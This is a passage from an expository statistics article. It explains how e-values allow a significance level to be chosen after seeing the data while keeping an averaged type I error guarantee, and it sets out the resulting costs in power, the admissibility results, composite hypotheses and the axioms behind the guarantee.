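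Now let the analyst choose α in any way at all, and let I be 1 if the test rejects H0 and 0 if it doesn't. Then, when H0 is true,

I/α ≤ e, and so E(I/α) ≤ E(e) ≤ 1.

The first inequality holds because the test rejects only when e is at least 1/α. It holds for each possible result, so it still holds if the analyst chose α after seeing the data. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) gives the same short proof and extends the guarantee to many hypotheses tested together, where falsely rejecting any one of them counts as an error.

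Under the guarantee, the weighted false rejections in 1,000 tests of true null hypotheses add up to at most 1,000 on average. That allows 50 at the 5% level, 10 at the 1% level, or 25 at 5% and 5 at 1%. The analyst who made 40 false rejections at 5% and 10 at 1% had a weighted total of 1,800.

Koning also proved the converse, that no other kind of test stays within this budget for every way of choosing the level. For any set of results, the choice that uses the most budget is the smallest level at which the test rejects, p, and it uses 1/p. The guarantee therefore holds for all choices only if 1/p has an expected value of at most 1 under H0, which makes 1/p an e-value. The reciprocal of an ordinary p-value doesn't meet this condition. An analyst can therefore claim a level of 1/150, or 0.67%, after getting an e-value of 150, but not after getting an ordinary p-value of 0.0067.

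### Losses fixed after the data

Grünwald follows Wald in describing tests by their losses. If a false rejection causes a loss of 20 units, a 5% test keeps the expected loss under H0 to at most 1 unit. Grünwald keeps such a limit, ℓ, but lets the available actions and their losses depend on the data. The user takes the most drastic action whose loss under H0 is at most eℓ. Because e has an expected value of at most 1 under H0, the expected loss is at most ℓ.

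Suppose that a useless vaccine causes a loss of 20ℓ if officials give it to everyone over 60, 100ℓ if to everyone over 40, and 500ℓ if to the whole population. With an e-value of 150, they can vaccinate everyone over 40. If they instead used 1/p, where p is an ordinary p-value, their expected loss under H0 would be 2.6ℓ, and it could grow without limit as they added more drastic actions.

Nobody may choose ℓ by looking at the data. Grünwald suggests setting it to the cost of doing nothing when one should have acted, which is L1 in the notation of the earlier sections. With this choice, a single available action and the likelihood ratio as the e-value, the rule is to act when

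f1(x)/f0(x) ≥ L0/L1.

The method doesn't require a prior, but in this case it leads to the same decisions that a Bayesian would make by giving each hypothesis a prior probability of one half.

Those can be bad decisions if a better prior is available. For the lamp manufacturer, nine batches in ten are good and either error costs 30 dollars. The rule above withholds a batch with two or more defectives, which loses an average of 7.95 dollars per batch, nearly three times as much as the best rule. The guarantee still holds, but it is too loose to exclude this rule, whose expected loss on a good batch is 7.93 dollars against a limit of 30.

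A Bayesian with a trustworthy prior can also wait until after seeing the data to learn the losses. The Bayes solution makes a separate decision for each result, so the derivation is unchanged if L0 and L1 depend on the result. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*. They add that the Bayesian approach has a serious drawback, because it gives no limit on type I errors that holds without a prior. E-values are therefore most useful when the people affected cannot agree on a prior, or when researchers publish a result without knowing who will use it.

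E-values could also help a drug regulator deter sponsors who know their drug is useless. If a trial costs 30 million dollars, the regulator could limit the market for the drug so that approval is worth at most 30 million dollars times the e-value. A useless drug would then bring in, on average, no more than the cost of its trial, even if the regulator set the size of the market after seeing the results.

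### The cost in power

For 25 lamps, the likelihood ratio is 10.1 with four defectives and 26.9 with five. Since a 5% claim requires an e-value of at least 20, the manufacturer has to find five defectives to withhold a batch. It then withholds 0.28% of good batches but ships 90% of bad ones. With the ordinary 5% test, four defectives are enough, and the manufacturer ships 76% of bad batches.

The loss of power is worse when the data are weak. In Koning's example of a reading like the one from the imprecise instrument in the earlier comparison, raising the likelihood-ratio threshold for a 5% claim from 3.14 to 20 lowers the power from 26% to less than 1%. However, using the threshold of 20 for every instrument avoids the waste of using the same α for all of them.

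The next table is for a better study, in which an ordinary one-sided 5% test has 80% power. The data are normal, and both hypotheses are simple.

| Rule | Power for a claim at 5% | Power for a claim at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test at one level, fixed beforehand | 80% | 56% |
| Claim 5% if p ≤ 0.03, and 1% if p ≤ 0.005 | 73% | 46% |
| Claim 5% if the likelihood ratio is at least 20, and 1% if it is at least 100 | 52% | 27% |

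The first row describes two separate tests, and the analyst has to commit to one. The test in the second row divides the budget between 25 false rejections at 5% and 5 at 1% in every 1,000 tests. Its e-value is 100 when p is at most 0.005, 20 when p is between 0.005 and 0.03, and zero otherwise. The likelihood ratio loses more power because it allows claims at every level, including levels the analyst may never need. Restoring its power for a 5% claim to 80% would take about 1.9 times as many observations.

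Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, describe this trade-off in clinical trials. Trial designers usually want a test that uses its whole α. Such a test is equivalent to an e-value of 1/α when it rejects and zero when it doesn't, so it can't support a claim at a stricter level. A test therefore can't both use its whole α and keep the level flexible.

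The coarseness of lamp counts partly removes this conflict. The ordinary test has a false positive rate of only 1.7%, although 5% is permitted. A manufacturer choosing only between 5% and 1% can claim 5% at four defectives and 1% at five or more, and the expected count is 0.014 × 20 + 0.0028 × 100, or about 0.55. This rule has the same power as the ordinary 5% test. The shipping of 90% of bad batches thus results from using the likelihood ratio as the e-value, and someone who needs fewer levels to choose from can use a better e-value.

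Collecting more data also helps, because e-values from separate samples can be multiplied. A manufacturer who has found four defectives has an e-value of 10.1. If two of the next 15 lamps are defective, the new sample gives a ratio of 2.7, and the product is 27. This procedure is Wald's sequential test without its lower limit. Grünwald says the best e-values can match the power of classical methods, but in many settings this requires the freedom to stop early or continue. Hartog and Lei concede that with a fixed sample size and standard models, even the best e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values.

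### Which tests cannot be improved

The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best test at a single level. Chugg and colleagues looked for a similar result for levels that can depend on the data, mainly with two simple hypotheses. They call a test admissible if no other test with the same guarantee has at least as much power at every available level and more power at one of them. With continuous data and no random draws, a test is admissible if its e-value meets three conditions.

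- Its expected value under H0 is exactly 1.
- It never falls as the likelihood ratio rises.
- It is always either zero or 1/α for one of the available levels.

The third condition rules out, for example, an e-value of 60 when the only available levels are 5% and 1%. It permits only the claims that an e-value of 20 would permit, so the user could have used the difference to raise the e-values for other results. If only one level is available, the three conditions leave only the Neyman-Pearson test. If several are available, a user cannot apply the best test at each level, because that breaks the guarantee, as the figure of 1.8 showed.

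A second definition of admissibility also lets the data influence the losses from type II errors. Under mild conditions, almost any e-value with an expected value of exactly 1 is then admissible, including many that have little to do with the likelihood ratio. Chugg and colleagues call this result "disappointingly liberal".

Even the stricter definition leaves many tests to choose from, as Neyman and Pearson's lemma did. The user has to divide a fixed budget among several levels instead of choosing one α. Someone who expects to need strong claims should save more of the budget for 1% and accept fewer claims at 5%. Koning points out that ordinary power can't guide this choice, since a test always rejects at the smallest level at which it rejects. He suggests assigning a utility to each possible e-value. If the utility is the logarithm of e, the likelihood ratio is the best choice. If the user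 cares only about 5% claims, the best choice is the ordinary 5% test. The user has to choose the e-value before seeing the data, whatever their utility, because trying several and reporting the largest would bring back the original problem.

### When a hypothesis covers many values

If H1 is composite, the user has to decide how to spread weight over its values. When H0 is simple, the averaged likelihood ratio f̄1(x)/f0(x) is an e-value for any weights, by the same calculation as before, so a bad choice reduces power, but the guarantee still holds. Suppose the data are 100 observations from a normal population with a known standard deviation of 1, and the true mean may lie on either side of zero. With the standard normal weights used for Lindley's paradox, a 5% claim requires a sample mean at least 3.27 standard errors from zero. Grünwald puts half the weight on each of two values chosen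 to suit the planned sample size and level, which lowers the requirement to 2.72, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary test.

If H0 is composite, the expected value of e must be at most 1 at every value H0 includes. In the lamp example, the likelihood ratio of 10% to 4% defective still meets this condition when H0 is "at most 4%". If a fraction p of the batch is defective, each lamp multiplies the expected ratio by 2.5p + 0.9375(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 4% and less than 1 when p is smaller.

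Averaging H0 over the manufacturer's records, as a Bayesian would, gives a guarantee that holds only on average over the good batches. The records show four batches with 2% defective for every three with 4%. If the manufacturer divides by the average probability under H0, four defectives in the sample give a ratio of 20.8, enough for a 5% claim. But for batches with 4% defective, the expected value of the ratio is 1.6, so the guarantee fails for those batches. A buyer who suspects that most good batches have 4% defective would have no reason to accept it.

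Brannath and Fischer mention a general solution called universal inference, which divides by the highest likelihood that any value in H0 gives to the data. If H0 is true, the result can't be larger than the ratio for the true value, so its expected value is at most 1, but the method may be very cautious. Some problems have a more specific solution. In the comparison of two radioactive samples, conditioning on the total count removes the unknown scale, so 3ʸ/2ᵗ is an e-value at any scale.

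Grünwald lists good e-values for several standard problems, including the t-test and the comparison of two proportions. He wrote that many regression models still lacked an e-value that was both powerful and easy to compute, especially in nonrandomized studies. Chugg and colleagues do not fully settle which tests are admissible for composite hypotheses.

The methods so far also require strong assumptions about how the data vary. Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) relax these assumptions for large samples in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference*. They use statistics whose expected value under H0 is at most 1 in the limit as the sample grows, much as ordinary tests rely on averages becoming approximately normal. They prove that in this setting too, a p-value allows a free choice of level only if it is the reciprocal of such a statistic.

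Their motivating example is an epidemiologist who calculates a 99% confidence interval for the risk from a vaccine, finds it too wide to guide policy, and wants to try 95% and then 90%. The older remedy, α-spending, divides a total α among analyses planned in advance, so each has less power and there can be only a few. Intervals based on e-values allow any number of attempts, but they are wider. Grünwald's 95% interval for a normal mean is about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one, even at the sample size and level he planned for.

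### Whether this is the right guarantee

All these results depend on dividing each false rejection by the claimed level and averaging. A stricter standard would require the probability of falsely rejecting H0, given that the analyst claims 1%, to be at most 1%. Koning shows that no useful test can meet it. The analyst in the first example claims 1% only when p is at most 0.01, so the test rejects every time the claim is made. Even someone who tests at 1% and cautiously reports each rejection as a 2% result would fail this standard, although dividing each false rejection by 2% gives an average of only 0.5.

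Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, admits that the arguments for the average had been heuristic, and derives it from three assumptions.

- Only the frequency of each reported decision matters, such as "reject at 1%" or "do not reject".
- For a level fixed in advance, the standard agrees with the classical one.
- If the level is chosen independently of the data, a choice among valid tests is valid, and a choice among invalid tests is invalid.

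Only the averaged ratio satisfies all three. Some researchers have instead required the probability of a false rejection to be at most the average level. This requirement is easy to abuse. The analyst in the first example could fail to reject and quote a level of 10% whenever p is above 0.10. The average level would be about 9.5% and the probability of a false rejection 5%, so the 1% and 5% claims would meet the requirement. The first assumption excludes this trick, because the level quoted with a failure to reject is not part of the decision.

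The third assumption separates e-values from ordinary p-values. Koning describes two faulty p-values. When H0 is true, one is below 0.01 in 2% of cases, and the other is below 0.05 in 8% of cases. If a coin decides which of them to report, the reported p-value can be valid. Anyone who thought that Cox's scientist should ignore the coin and calculate α for the instrument actually used will find this hard to accept. Mixing two faulty e-values in this way can't produce a valid one. But a cautious e-value can offset a faulty one, since expected values of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1, so e-values don't fully satisfy the demand to condition on the coin's result either.

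Grünwald warns that the guarantee does not mean that at most 1% of all claims made at the 1% level are false. Suppose researchers use the likelihood ratio in studies like those in the power table, and H0 is true in 99 studies out of 100. About 26% of their claims at 1% or a stricter level will then be false, even though they have followed the method correctly.
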